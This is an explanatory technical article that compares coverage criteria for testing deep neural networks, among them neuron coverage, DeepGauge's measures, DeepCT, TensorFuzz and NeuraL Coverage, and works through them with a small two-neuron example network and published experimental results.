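# Combining coverage signals to test deep neural networks beyond neuron coverage

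## What is neuron coverage, and what can it miss?

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network, as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, which software engineers use to see how much of a program their tests run. Its well-known weakness is that a handful of inputs can be enough to reach 100%. Researchers have therefore proposed finer measures, which record how strongly neurons fire, which neurons in a layer fire together or how one layer acts on the next, and built test generators that use several of these measures at once. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, the earliest of them by Pei and colleagues.

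### Networks, activations and code coverage

A neural network consists of small computing units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the pixel values of an image. The output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum u through an activation function. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A neuron whose activation is zero has no influence on the next layer. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the answer is usually the class whose output neuron has the largest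 value.

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to illustrate most of what follows:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.1)

z = h1 + h2 − 0.4

Its hidden layer has two neurons, h1 and h2, and its output is z. The answer is "different" if z is above 0 and "same" otherwise. The neuron h1 fires when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.1, and h2 fires when x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.1. The network is small enough that anyone can work out from the formulas that it answers "different" exactly when its two inputs are more than 0.5 apart. Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons, and their weights are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer, so testers have to feed them inputs and observe what happens.

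Testers of ordinary software are in a better position because they can use the source code to see where to look. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the test suite (the set of test inputs) runs at least once. Full branch coverage also requires the tests to take every branch of every "if". Low coverage is informative because tests cannot reveal a bug in code they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular number. Random tests will practically never hit that number, but a coverage report will show the line that no test has reached. High coverage is weaker evidence. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) note that several safety standards use structural coverage for assessment, although how far coverage ensures that a program works correctly is debatable.

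A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that the code that runs a network is basically a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple operations on each element. The code may contain many branches, but most depend on the size of the matrices, not their values. Two inputs can therefore follow the same lines and branches and still receive quite different answers. In the small network above, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) go through the same operations up to the final comparison with zero, but the numbers along the way differ in size.

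### Fuzzing, and how to tell that an answer is wrong

Most test generators in this field adapt coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique that tools such as AFL and libFuzzer made popular for conventional programs. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds. It chooses a seed, alters it, runs the program on the result and checks whether anything went wrong. If the altered input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. It repeats this process until time runs out or coverage reaches a target. Keeping these inputs helps because hard-to-reach code often lies behind several conditions, and an input that has passed one of them is a better starting point for passing the next than a fresh input.

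Fuzzing a neural network follows the same loop with different parts. The seeds are images, sentences or sound recordings. An alteration may change an image's brightness, rotate it, blur it or add artificial fog, or it may replace a word in a text with a synonym. Odena and Goodfellow add random noise to images and clip the result to the range of pixel values the network was trained on. They can also cap the total change to any pixel, so that an altered picture of a digit plausibly still shows the same digit. The fuzzer uses a coverage criterion instead of tracking executed code. The criterion is a rule that lists what a test suite should exercise inside the network and measures how much of that list the suite has exercised. When a generator uses the criterion's value to decide what to try next, that value is called a coverage signal.

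Coverage alone does not reveal mistakes. The tester also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the network's answer to a test is wrong. Human labels are the obvious choice, but they are expensive when a generator produces thousands of new inputs. Two automatic substitutes are common.

One substitute compares several networks trained for the same task. If one self-driving network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong. This oracle needs more than one network, and it cannot detect a mistake that all of them make. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that shared mistakes can occur but consider them rare, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, are less confident. In their experiments, shared errors passed as correct behaviour and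 correct inputs were counted as errors. They add that one group of experts may well build all the available networks with the same methods and the same flaws. Full neuron coverage does not ensure that a shared error is detected, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) also points out. The comparison can also fail to find differences between very similar networks. When Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with a copy whose training data differed by a single image, their tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 10,000 differing images, it needed about 257 steps on average.

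The other substitute, a metamorphic oracle, needs only one network. The tester alters an input in a way that should not change the network's answer, and the oracle reports an error if the answer changes. In one failure from *DeepXplore*, a driving network turns left on a photograph of a road but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. In the small network, swapping x1 and x2 should never change the answer. The oracle is reliable only if the alteration is harmless. Enough blur makes any digit unreadable, and a changed answer then does not show a fault in the network. If the network gives the same wrong answer before and after the alteration, the oracle also misses this error.

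### The formula and the first tool

Let N be the set of all neurons, T the test suite, t the threshold, and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. Neuron coverage is then

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where the bars stand for the number of elements in a set. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", which would require every single test to activate the neuron. The verbal definition and the algorithm in the same paper make clear that one input suffices.) *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the measure as a variant of statement coverage, with neurons in the place of statements.

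*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form that many later criteria fit. A criterion of this form splits the network into units, scores each unit by its behaviour over the whole test suite, and adds up the scores, usually dividing the total by the number of units. In neuron coverage, each unit is a single neuron, which scores 1 if its highest activation over the suite reaches the threshold and 0 if not. Other criteria use groups of neurons, from one layer or several, as units.

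The rule's simplicity has merits. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage criterion should never fall when a tester adds inputs, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. Unlike some more refined criteria, neuron coverage meets all three requirements, because a neuron that has fired once remains covered and the share of covered neurons cannot exceed 100%.

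DeepXplore, the tool that came with the measure, looks for inputs that do two things at once: make several networks disagree, and activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. It starts from a seed to which all the networks assign the same class c. It picks one network at random, F_j, and a so far inactive neuron n, and then changes the input x so as to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

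where the sum runs over all networks except F_j. The expression F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. The first two terms push F_j away from the shared answer while the other networks hold on to it. The last term pushes the chosen neuron towards its threshold. The weight λ1 controls how much effort goes into changing the mind of F_j, so to speak, and λ2 controls how much goes into coverage.

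Every term is differentiable, so DeepXplore can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the input raises the total fastest. The tool takes a step in that direction and repeats the process. Before each step, it adjusts the gradient so that the input stays realistic. For photographs, it may allow only a uniform change in brightness, or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest file, so that the app keeps working. Once the networks disagree, the tool saves the input as a test, updates its record of active neurons and moves to the next seed. Guo and colleagues list DeepXplore with the fuzzers, although it lacks the last step of the fuzzing loop, which is to put the new test back into the pool of seeds.

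Pei and colleagues applied the tool to fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. They started from 2,000 seed inputs per network and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks disagree.

### How hard is it to reach full coverage?

To show that neuron coverage is more informative than code coverage, Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of the fifteen networks. The inputs executed every line of Python code in every case, but neuron coverage, with a threshold of 0.75, never exceeded 34%. It was 25.7% to 33.1% for the three digit classifiers and 0.3% to 1.5% for the three large photograph classifiers.

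This comparison is convincing evidence against code coverage but only weak support for neuron coverage. Almost any measure based on activations would beat one that reaches its maximum with the first few inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the remaining 66% or more corresponds to behaviour worth testing. The figures also depend heavily on the threshold. Where layers produced values in different ranges, the activations in each layer were rescaled so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A neuron then passes a threshold of 0.75 only if its activation comes close to the strongest in its layer on that input, which is a demanding condition in a layer with thousands of neurons. Even the complete set of 10,000 test digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers at this threshold, while the complete set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons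 in its networks.

With a threshold of 0, a few inputs can activate every neuron. Sekhon and Fleming ran the DeepXplore code at that setting on LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, and reached 100% neuron coverage with two inputs. They report that most inputs activated all the neurons. After coverage reached 100%, they still found many more inputs that produced wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also note that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100% coverage, and Odena and Goodfellow cite that group's finding that 25 random digits come close to it.

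Sekhon and Fleming report an average of 30.5% neuron coverage for ten random inputs over three digit classifiers, also at a threshold of 0. This fits badly with the rest of their paper, since neurons that nearly always fire should give higher coverage. The figure may come from the earlier paper by Pei and colleagues, because it is exactly the mean of the three values they published for a threshold of 0.75. The result with two inputs does not depend on it.

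Pei and colleagues tested what the coverage term contributes to DeepXplore by running the tool on 2,000 digits with λ2 set to 1 and then to 0, which switches the term off, in each of three runs. With the term on, neuron coverage rose by little more than one percentage point in each run, for example from 69.4% to 70.6%. The generated images also differed more from their seeds. The average sum of pixel differences rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run and from 170.8 to 182.7 in the third. The number of disagreements fell in all three runs, from 871 to 776 in the first. Pei and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in exchange for more variety, since a tool can easily produce hundreds of near-copies of one error. That is reasonable, but they measured variety in pixels and did not count distinct causes of error, so the experiment does not show that the coverage term uncovered more kinds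 of fault. Later evidence that higher coverage finds more errors is weak, as Ren and colleagues found for language models.

### Full coverage of the small network

In the small network, a test suite can cover every hidden neuron without producing both of the network's possible answers. With a threshold of 0, the suite consisting of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is an example. On (1, 0) the hidden neurons have the activations h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0, and on (0, 1) these values are swapped. Both neurons have fired, so neuron coverage of the hidden layer is 100%. But z equals 0.5 in both tests, so the network answers "different" each time and never "same".

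Suppose training went wrong and left the output as z = h1 + h2 + 0.1. This network answers "different" to every input, including (0.5, 0.5), yet it passes both tests with the same 100% coverage. Neither automatic oracle detects the fault, because the faulty network agrees with the correct one on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and swapping the two inputs turns one test into the other without changing the answer.

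A fuzzer guided only by neuron coverage would have trouble getting any further. It would still check each new input, but it would keep none of them, since coverage cannot grow beyond 100%. Suppose each alteration can change each number by at most 0.1. Starting from (1, 0), the fuzzer can reach (0.9, 0.1), where the two numbers are 0.8 apart and both networks answer "different". It discards this input and returns to (1, 0). If it had kept the input and taken two more steps in the same direction, it would have reached (0.7, 0.3), where the correct network answers "same" and the faulty one does not.

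Raising the threshold does not help here. Whenever h1 or h2 exceeds 0.4, z is above 0 and the network answers "different". With a threshold of 0.4 or more, every input that activates a hidden neuron gets that answer, so a generator guided by coverage would move away from the untested answer.

A tester could require at least one input for each answer. Guo and colleagues describe criteria of this type, which use only a network's outputs and measure how the tests spread over the classes. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the suite would expose the faulty network, but the tests would still miss a different fault. A network with z = h1 + h2 − 0.8 gives the expected answer on all three tests, yet it wrongly answers "same" whenever the two numbers are more than 0.5 but no more than 0.9 apart.

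### What the threshold throws away

That last fault concerns how strongly a hidden neuron has to fire before the answer changes, but neuron coverage records only whether the activation passes the threshold. On (0.6, 0) the activation of h1 is 0.5 and the correct network answers "different". On (0.4, 0) the activation is 0.3 and the answer is "same". In both cases h1 is on and h2 is off, so the two inputs count the same towards neuron coverage. This is normal in larger networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) observes that, unlike in traditional programs, every test exercises almost every neuron, and behaviour changes because the output values change. Running a neuron once or a few times may therefore not be enough to expose a weakness. Kim and colleagues defend thresholds because a criterion that uses them does not fall as tests accumulate,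 but they grant that a threshold divides a neuron's output artificially and misses its true shape.

Neuron coverage also doesn't record which neurons fire together. A neuron counts as covered if any test activates it, so two neurons can both be covered without ever firing in the same test. Pei and colleagues motivate their work with an imaginary classifier of faces and cars that mistakes a clown for a car. They argue that regular testing would never reveal this error because a test image is very unlikely to show a red nose, and so to make the "nose" and "red" neurons fire strongly at the same time. But their own measure doesn't require such an image either. An ordinary face covers the "nose" neuron and a red car covers the "red" neuron, so the two pictures together fully cover both.

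The paper's data suggest that such combinations carry information. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, out of about 84 per image, while two images of different digits shared only 45.9. The paper presents this as support for neuron coverage because different classes activate different neurons. But the comparison uses the full set of active neurons for each image, and neuron coverage loses that information when it combines all the tests into one total. In the small network, the two tests never produce the combination with both hidden neurons off.

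Finally, the formula does not measure how a neuron affects the rest of the network. Sekhon and Fleming stress that a neuron's value depends on the neurons in the previous layer, both individually and in combination. They argue that a criterion should capture both, but neuron coverage captures neither. If one removes the connection from h2 to z, so that z = h1 − 0.4, the network answers "same" to (0, 1) instead of "different". The two hidden neurons fire exactly as before, and the coverage of the hidden layer is still 100%, although h2 no longer affects the answer.

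## How can the joint activity of a layer be covered?

Neuron coverage discards information about how strongly neurons fire and which of them fire together, but other criteria can recover it in several ways. The simplest is to divide each neuron's activation range into intervals for the tests to cover. Other criteria apply to a whole layer and measure which neurons have the highest activations, which are active at the same time, or how widely the layer's activations spread over the test suite.

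### Splitting a neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five coverage criteria, which later test generators have also used as joint objectives. Three of them concern individual neurons. A tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). Ma and colleagues call the values between these bounds the neuron's major function region and the values beyond them its corner-case region. They reason that training shapes the network's behaviour, so an activation outside the range seen in training is a sign of unusual behaviour. Faults can occur in both regions, so tests should reach both.

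k-multisection neuron coverage measures how well a test suite fills the major function region. It splits the range from low(n) to high(n) into k equal sections and counts the sections that contain the activation of at least one test:

KMNCov(T, k) = (number of covered sections, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose that h1 and h2 in the small network both had activations between 0 and 0.8 on the training inputs. With k = 4, each neuron has the sections 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4, 0.4–0.6 and 0.6–0.8, which makes eight targets. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were enough for full neuron coverage, reach only two of the eight, or 25%. Each neuron's activation is 0 in one test, which covers its lowest section, and 0.9 in the other, which is above the range. The criterion also separates (0.4, 0) from (0.6, 0), which neuron coverage treats alike, because h1's activations on them, 0.3 and 0.5, fall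 in different sections.

Six tests complete the set: (0.4, 0), (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0) and the same three with the numbers swapped. If the tester knows the correct outputs, this suite exposes both faulty networks described earlier. The one that always outputs "different" fails on (0.4, 0), and the one with z = h1 + h2 − 0.8 fails on (0.6, 0).

A smaller fault can still go undetected. A network with z = h1 + h2 − 0.45 errs only when the active hidden neuron has an activation between 0.4 and 0.45. The test at 0.5 covers the section containing this band without testing the band itself. With k = 16, one of the sections would match the band exactly, but in a real network nobody knows where such a band lies, and a larger k adds more sections to cover. Each test covers at most one section per neuron, so a suite of 5,000 tests cannot exceed 50% coverage when k is 10,000. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5%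 and 22.8% with 5,000 photographs on two large classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

They tried k = 1,000 and k = 10,000 but gave no rule for choosing between them. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, note that the effect of k remained an open question. They instead measure how far the distribution of a neuron's activations departs from an even spread over its range, which requires no sections.

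Two further criteria count visits to the corner-case region:

NBCov(T) = (neurons pushed above high(n) + neurons pushed below low(n)) / (2 × |N|)

SNACov(T) = (neurons pushed above high(n)) / |N|

The first is neuron boundary coverage and the second is strong neuron activation coverage. Boundary coverage counts neuron outputs above the upper bound and below the lower bound, while strong activation coverage counts only those above the upper bound, so a generator that follows both receives much of the same information twice. In the small network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) push each hidden neuron to 0.9, above its upper bound of 0.8. Strong activation coverage is then 100%, while boundary coverage is 50% and cannot rise further because ReLU doesn't produce values below 0. Ma and colleagues found that strong activation coverage was higher than boundary coverage in most of their settings and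 suggest ReLU as the likely reason.

One experiment tested whether the criteria respond to faults by adding an equal number of adversarial examples to a set of ordinary test images. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the network gets them wrong. Coverage generally rose with the added examples. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, the examples from one attack raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%.

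Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may make finding defects more likely but does not guarantee it. Their comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the enlarged suites contained 20,000 digits, the original contained 10,000, and adding inputs cannot lower these scores. Without a suite that adds 10,000 more ordinary digits, we cannot tell how much of the rise comes from size alone.

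### Which neurons lead a layer

The other two criteria from *DeepGauge* compare the neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In the small network with k = 1, h1 is the most active hidden neuron on (1, 0) and h2 is on (0, 1), so the two tests again cover the hidden layer completely. The ranking does not reflect how far apart the activations are. On (0.2, 0), h1 still ranks first with an activation of only 0.1, although the network outputs "same" instead of "different".

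To count top-k neuron patterns, the tester records the k most active neurons in every layer for each test input, then counts the distinct patterns across the suite. Each pattern shows which neurons were most active together on a single input, information that is lost in the coverage percentage. In the smallest digit classifier, the 10,000 test digits produced 76 patterns with k = 1 and 3,716 with k = 3.

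On large networks, the pattern count is uninformative because almost every image has its own pattern. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, even with k = 1. The count is then little more than the number of images, and a fuzzer guided by it would keep almost every input. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage that patterns can distinguish inputs, but add that this depends on choosing a suitable k for the network.

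### Combinations of on and off

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) introduces DeepCT, a method adapted from conventional software testing, in which testers often check a few settings at a time because there are too many complete configurations to test. DeepCT treats each neuron in a layer as either on or off and groups the neurons t at a time. Each group has 2^t possible on/off configurations, so a pair has four.

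Sparse coverage is the share of neuron groups for which the test suite has produced every configuration. Dense coverage is the share of all configurations, over all groups, that the suite has produced. A third measure, (p, t)-completeness, is the share of groups for which at least a proportion p of the configurations has occurred. In the paper's example, four neurons form six pairs, and the suite produces all four configurations for four of the pairs and two configurations for each of the other two. Sparse coverage is 4/6, or about 67%, and dense coverage is (4 × 4 + 2 × 2)/24, or about 83%. The (p, t)-completeness is 100% when p is 0.5 and 67% when p is 0.75.

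The number of targets grows quickly with group size. A layer with 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, each with four possible configurations, which makes 19,800 pairwise targets. Groups of three bring the number to almost 1.3 million. Each test covers many targets at once, since it puts every pair into one configuration. But a tester cannot switch neurons on and off directly and has to find an input that produces the desired configuration.

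Such an input may not exist. The small network's hidden layer has a single pair of neurons, and the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce two of its four configurations, one with only h1 on and one with only h2 on. Adding (0, 0) produces the configuration with both off and exposes the network that always answers "different". The fourth configuration, with both neurons on, is impossible because x1 would have to exceed x2 by more than 0.1 while x2 exceeded x1 by more than 0.1. Dense coverage therefore cannot exceed 75%, and sparse coverage stays at 0% because the only pair can never be complete.

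In this network, the formulas show that the fourth configuration is impossible. In a large network, a failed search does not prove that a combination is impossible, so a tester who sees 75% coverage cannot tell whether any of the missing quarter can be reached. A fuzzer may also spend much of its time on unreachable targets. Kim and colleagues point out that conventional programs have unreachable targets too and, citing a textbook by Ammann and Offutt, that these are rare in practice. They are probably less rare in neural networks, because all neurons in a layer respond to the same inputs, and neurons that respond to opposite features, like h1 and h2, will often exclude each other.

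Pairwise coverage and k-multisection coverage also show why a tester might want more than one criterion. The tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) produce every possible on/off pair but reach only two of the eight sections. The six tests that fill all eight sections never switch both neurons off, so they miss one of the pairs. Kim and colleagues expect that for most pairs of criteria, satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying the other.

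### Distance from what the fuzzer has already seen

Odena and Goodfellow's tool, TensorFuzz, checks coverage without a list of targets. They wanted a check that was fast, worked with any architecture, was hard to exhaust and let a fuzzer progress in small steps. Counting every new set of activations as new coverage would not help, because almost every input produces one.

TensorFuzz stores the activations of each input in its pool as a vector, or list of numbers. For a new input, the tool finds the nearest stored vector and measures the Euclidean distance to it (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). If the distance exceeds a chosen limit L, the fuzzer adds the input to its pool. The user decides which activations to include. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using only the logits (the raw class scores in the output layer) or the layer before them.

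In the small network, this rule can help a fuzzer progress where neuron coverage leaves it stuck. Suppose again that an alteration changes each input number by at most 0.1, and let L be 0.15. The fuzzer starts at (1, 0), where the hidden layer's vector is (0.9, 0). The altered input (0.9, 0.1) gives the vector (0.7, 0). The two vectors are 0.2 apart, which is more than L, so the fuzzer keeps the new input. Two more alterations take it to (0.8, 0.2) and then to (0.7, 0.3), where the network that always answers "different" is wrong.

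With L = 0.25 the fuzzer would never leave its starting point, because no single alteration can change a hidden activation by more than 0.2. A very small L instead fills the pool with near-copies. The size of the pool also depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose L = 0.5 and three inputs give h1 the activations 0, 0.4 and 0.8 while h2 stays at 0. In that order, the fuzzer stores the first and third inputs. If it starts with 0.4, it stores only that input, because the other two are too close to it.

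Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on a digit classifier with a deliberately careless implementation of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on its validation data, and no digit in the dataset caused a numerical error. But the fuzzer soon found inputs that made the calculation return "not a number", from several random starting states of the network. This shows that such a fuzzer can find rare errors that an ordinary test set misses, although the researchers had deliberately introduced the flaw in this case.

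### NeuraL Coverage

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) argue that a tester should study the activations of a layer together, as continuous numbers. They built three models around the same two-neuron layer: a digit classifier, a generator of random digits and a generator of requested digits. When they plotted one neuron's activation against the other's, the points formed a clearly different shape for each model. The range of each neuron alone would hardly reveal this difference.

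From such observations they derive eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe the continuous output of a neuron precisely.
2. It should capture correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It should take account of density, that is, of which regions of this distribution are crowded and which are nearly empty.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
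6. It should work as a series of matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. It should be able to process a new test without going through all the earlier ones.
8. It should preferably have no hyperparameters, which are settings such as k or L that the user has to choose.

Yuan and colleagues propose NeuraL Coverage (NLC) and judge it the only one of the thirteen criteria they compare that meets all eight requirements. They set the requirements and designed NLC in the same paper, so this judgment is not independent.

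NLC rests on variance and covariance. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i on a test and μ_i its average over the suite. The covariance of neurons i and j is

cov(i, j) = average over all tests of (a_i − μ_i) × (a_j − μ_j)

It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. For i = j the formula gives the variance, which measures how widely a single neuron's activations spread. A layer with m neurons has m × m such values, and together they form its covariance matrix. NLC reduces the matrix to one number by averaging the absolute values of its entries, and then adds up the layers:

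NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

NLC(network) = Σ NLC(layer), over all layers

For the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden activations in the small network are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Each neuron's average is 0.45, and its activations lie 0.45 above and below that average, so each variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. The covariance is −0.2025 because one neuron is high when the other is low. All four entries of the covariance matrix have the absolute value 0.2025, so the layer's score is also 0.2025. For the tests (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), the activations reach only 0.5 and the score falls to 0.0625. NLC thus reflects how strong the activations are without using a threshold.

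The calculation is fairly fast because the tester can update the averages and the matrix with each new batch. It took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 small photographs on a ResNet classifier, compared with 2.3 for neuron coverage, 75.9 for TensorFuzz's rule and 431.5 for top-k patterns.

Because NLC takes absolute values, a layer in which two neurons always fire together can receive the same score as one in which they always alternate. Yuan and colleagues criticise older criteria because the scores would not change if the cloud of points for one class turned by 90 degrees. For a single cloud on its own, NLC's score doesn't change either, because the turn only swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance.

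### How well NLC did in experiments

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether NLC reflects how varied a test suite is. They compared a dataset's original test images with two artificial suites, both made by adding random noise to only 100 of those images. One was as large as the original suite and the other was ten times larger. They assumed that a good criterion would rank the original suite first, the larger artificial suite second and the smaller one last.

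NLC ranked the original images first, the large artificial suite second and the small one third for all three image classifiers that Yuan and colleagues tried, on both the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, the original images raised NLC by 1.03 above its value for the training data, the large artificial suite by 0.47 and the small one by 0.05. Most other criteria ranked the large artificial suite first. In the same network, the original suite produced 10,000 top-10 patterns, while the 100,000 noisy copies produced 100,000. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond more to the number of tests than to their variety.

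The second experiment used adversarial examples made from training images with two standard attacks. On the same network, NLC rose by 1.0 for the ordinary test images and by 2.4 and 22.9 for the two adversarial suites, while neuron coverage rose less for the adversarial suites than for the ordinary images. Boundary coverage was also higher for the adversarial suites. To find out whether the errors or the alterations themselves raised boundary coverage, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept only changes that did not affect the network's answer. They expected a score above zero but below that of the full test set. Only NLC's score was in this range in every case.

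The third experiment, the most relevant to test generation, used a fuzzer that started with 1,000 test images and ran for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. In each round, the fuzzer tried up to 50 alterations of an image, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of style, and kept the first that stayed within set limits and raised coverage. In the random baseline, it accepted every alteration without checking coverage or the limits. The following results are for ResNet50.

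| Signal | CIFAR-10: wrong answers / images kept | ImageNet: wrong answers / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 37 / 52 | 7,902 / 10,000 |
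| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC produced the most wrong answers and, among the signals that kept more than a thousand images, the highest share of wrong answers. On ImageNet, its errors were spread over 732 wrong classes, compared with 595 for random alteration. Its images scored slightly better than those of the other signals on an automatic measure of how natural images look.

The raw counts make some criteria look further behind than they are, because a fuzzer keeps few images when its signal rarely rises. The fuzzer guided by neuron coverage kept only 1,817 images on CIFAR-10, but 59% of them caused errors, compared with 47% for random alteration. The results for TensorFuzz's rule depend heavily on its distance limit. Yuan and colleagues set the limit at 10 for CIFAR-10, where the fuzzer kept 52 images, and at 1,000 for ImageNet, where it kept 10,000.

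The 8,716 wrong answers represent fewer separate faults, because the fuzzer also altered images it had already kept, and an error could pass from one image to those made from it. Each alteration could change every pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, and the fuzzer compared each image only with the one it was made from, so some of the final images may no longer show their original subject clearly.

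### The critique by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues concluded in 2026 that NLC, unlike neuron coverage, does not meet their three requirements for a coverage criterion. In its original form, NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs. In the small network, adding (0, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers each variance from 0.2025 to 0.18 and changes the covariance from −0.2025 to −0.09. The layer's score drops to (0.18 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.135, even though the new test produces the missing on/off pair and exposes a faulty network.

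Yuan and colleagues had noticed that variance can fall, so they added a rule that NLC changes only when a new input raises it. Otherwise, the tester restores the previous value. The rule prevents the drop, but the same three inputs can now produce different scores depending on their order. If (0, 0) comes last, the tester discards it and the score remains 0.2025. If (0, 0) comes first, each of the next two tests raises the score, and it ends at 0.135.

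To measure the effect in practice, Kim and colleagues fed the same test images to the same networks in 20 random orders. The lowest NLC was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. These differences are too small to overturn the rankings in the first experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where the original suite scored at least twice as high as the artificial ones. But they would matter to a tester checking whether a few hundred new images have improved a suite.

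Kim and colleagues say that none of the earlier criteria they examined has the same shortcoming. But TensorFuzz's rule has a similar one, because the number of vectors it stores also depends on the order of the inputs.

NLC has no maximum, so it gives testers no stopping point. Yuan and colleagues accept this. They argue that coverage of a neural network is not simply analogous to coverage of a program, and advise developers to push NLC as high as they can. They also rightly observe that reaching 100% on an older criterion doesn't mean that the tests have explored all of the network's behaviour.

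Kim and colleagues also question what NLC measures, because the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total in every network and dataset they examined. The last layer of a classifier holds the class scores, so NLC mainly reflects how widely those scores vary and captures little about the hidden layers. One could defend this emphasis because later layers represent more abstract features, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but NLC is supposed to cover every layer.

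NLC averages the entries of a layer's covariance matrix, which removes the matrix's structure. Kim and colleagues compare two matrices for three neurons, in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first matrix, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two. In the second matrix, only the first and third neurons are related, with a covariance of 2. NLC gives both matrices the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, a standard measure of the volume that the data occupy, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second.

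In the small network, the determinant is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose activations lie on a single line, and adding the useful test, (0, 0), raises it to 0.0243. But it remains 0 whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, or when even one neuron's activation never changes. Both situations are common in large networks. Kim and colleagues also concede that the determinant would not fix the main defects they find in NLC.

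Their last objection is to the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. Noisy copies of 100 images look repetitive to a person but may produce varied activations in a network. Kim and colleagues compared activation histograms and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images closely resembled the full test set, while noisy copies of 100 images from a single cluster did not. This weakens the assumed ranking but doesn't reverse it, because two test suites can have similar average histograms even if one contains far fewer distinct cases.

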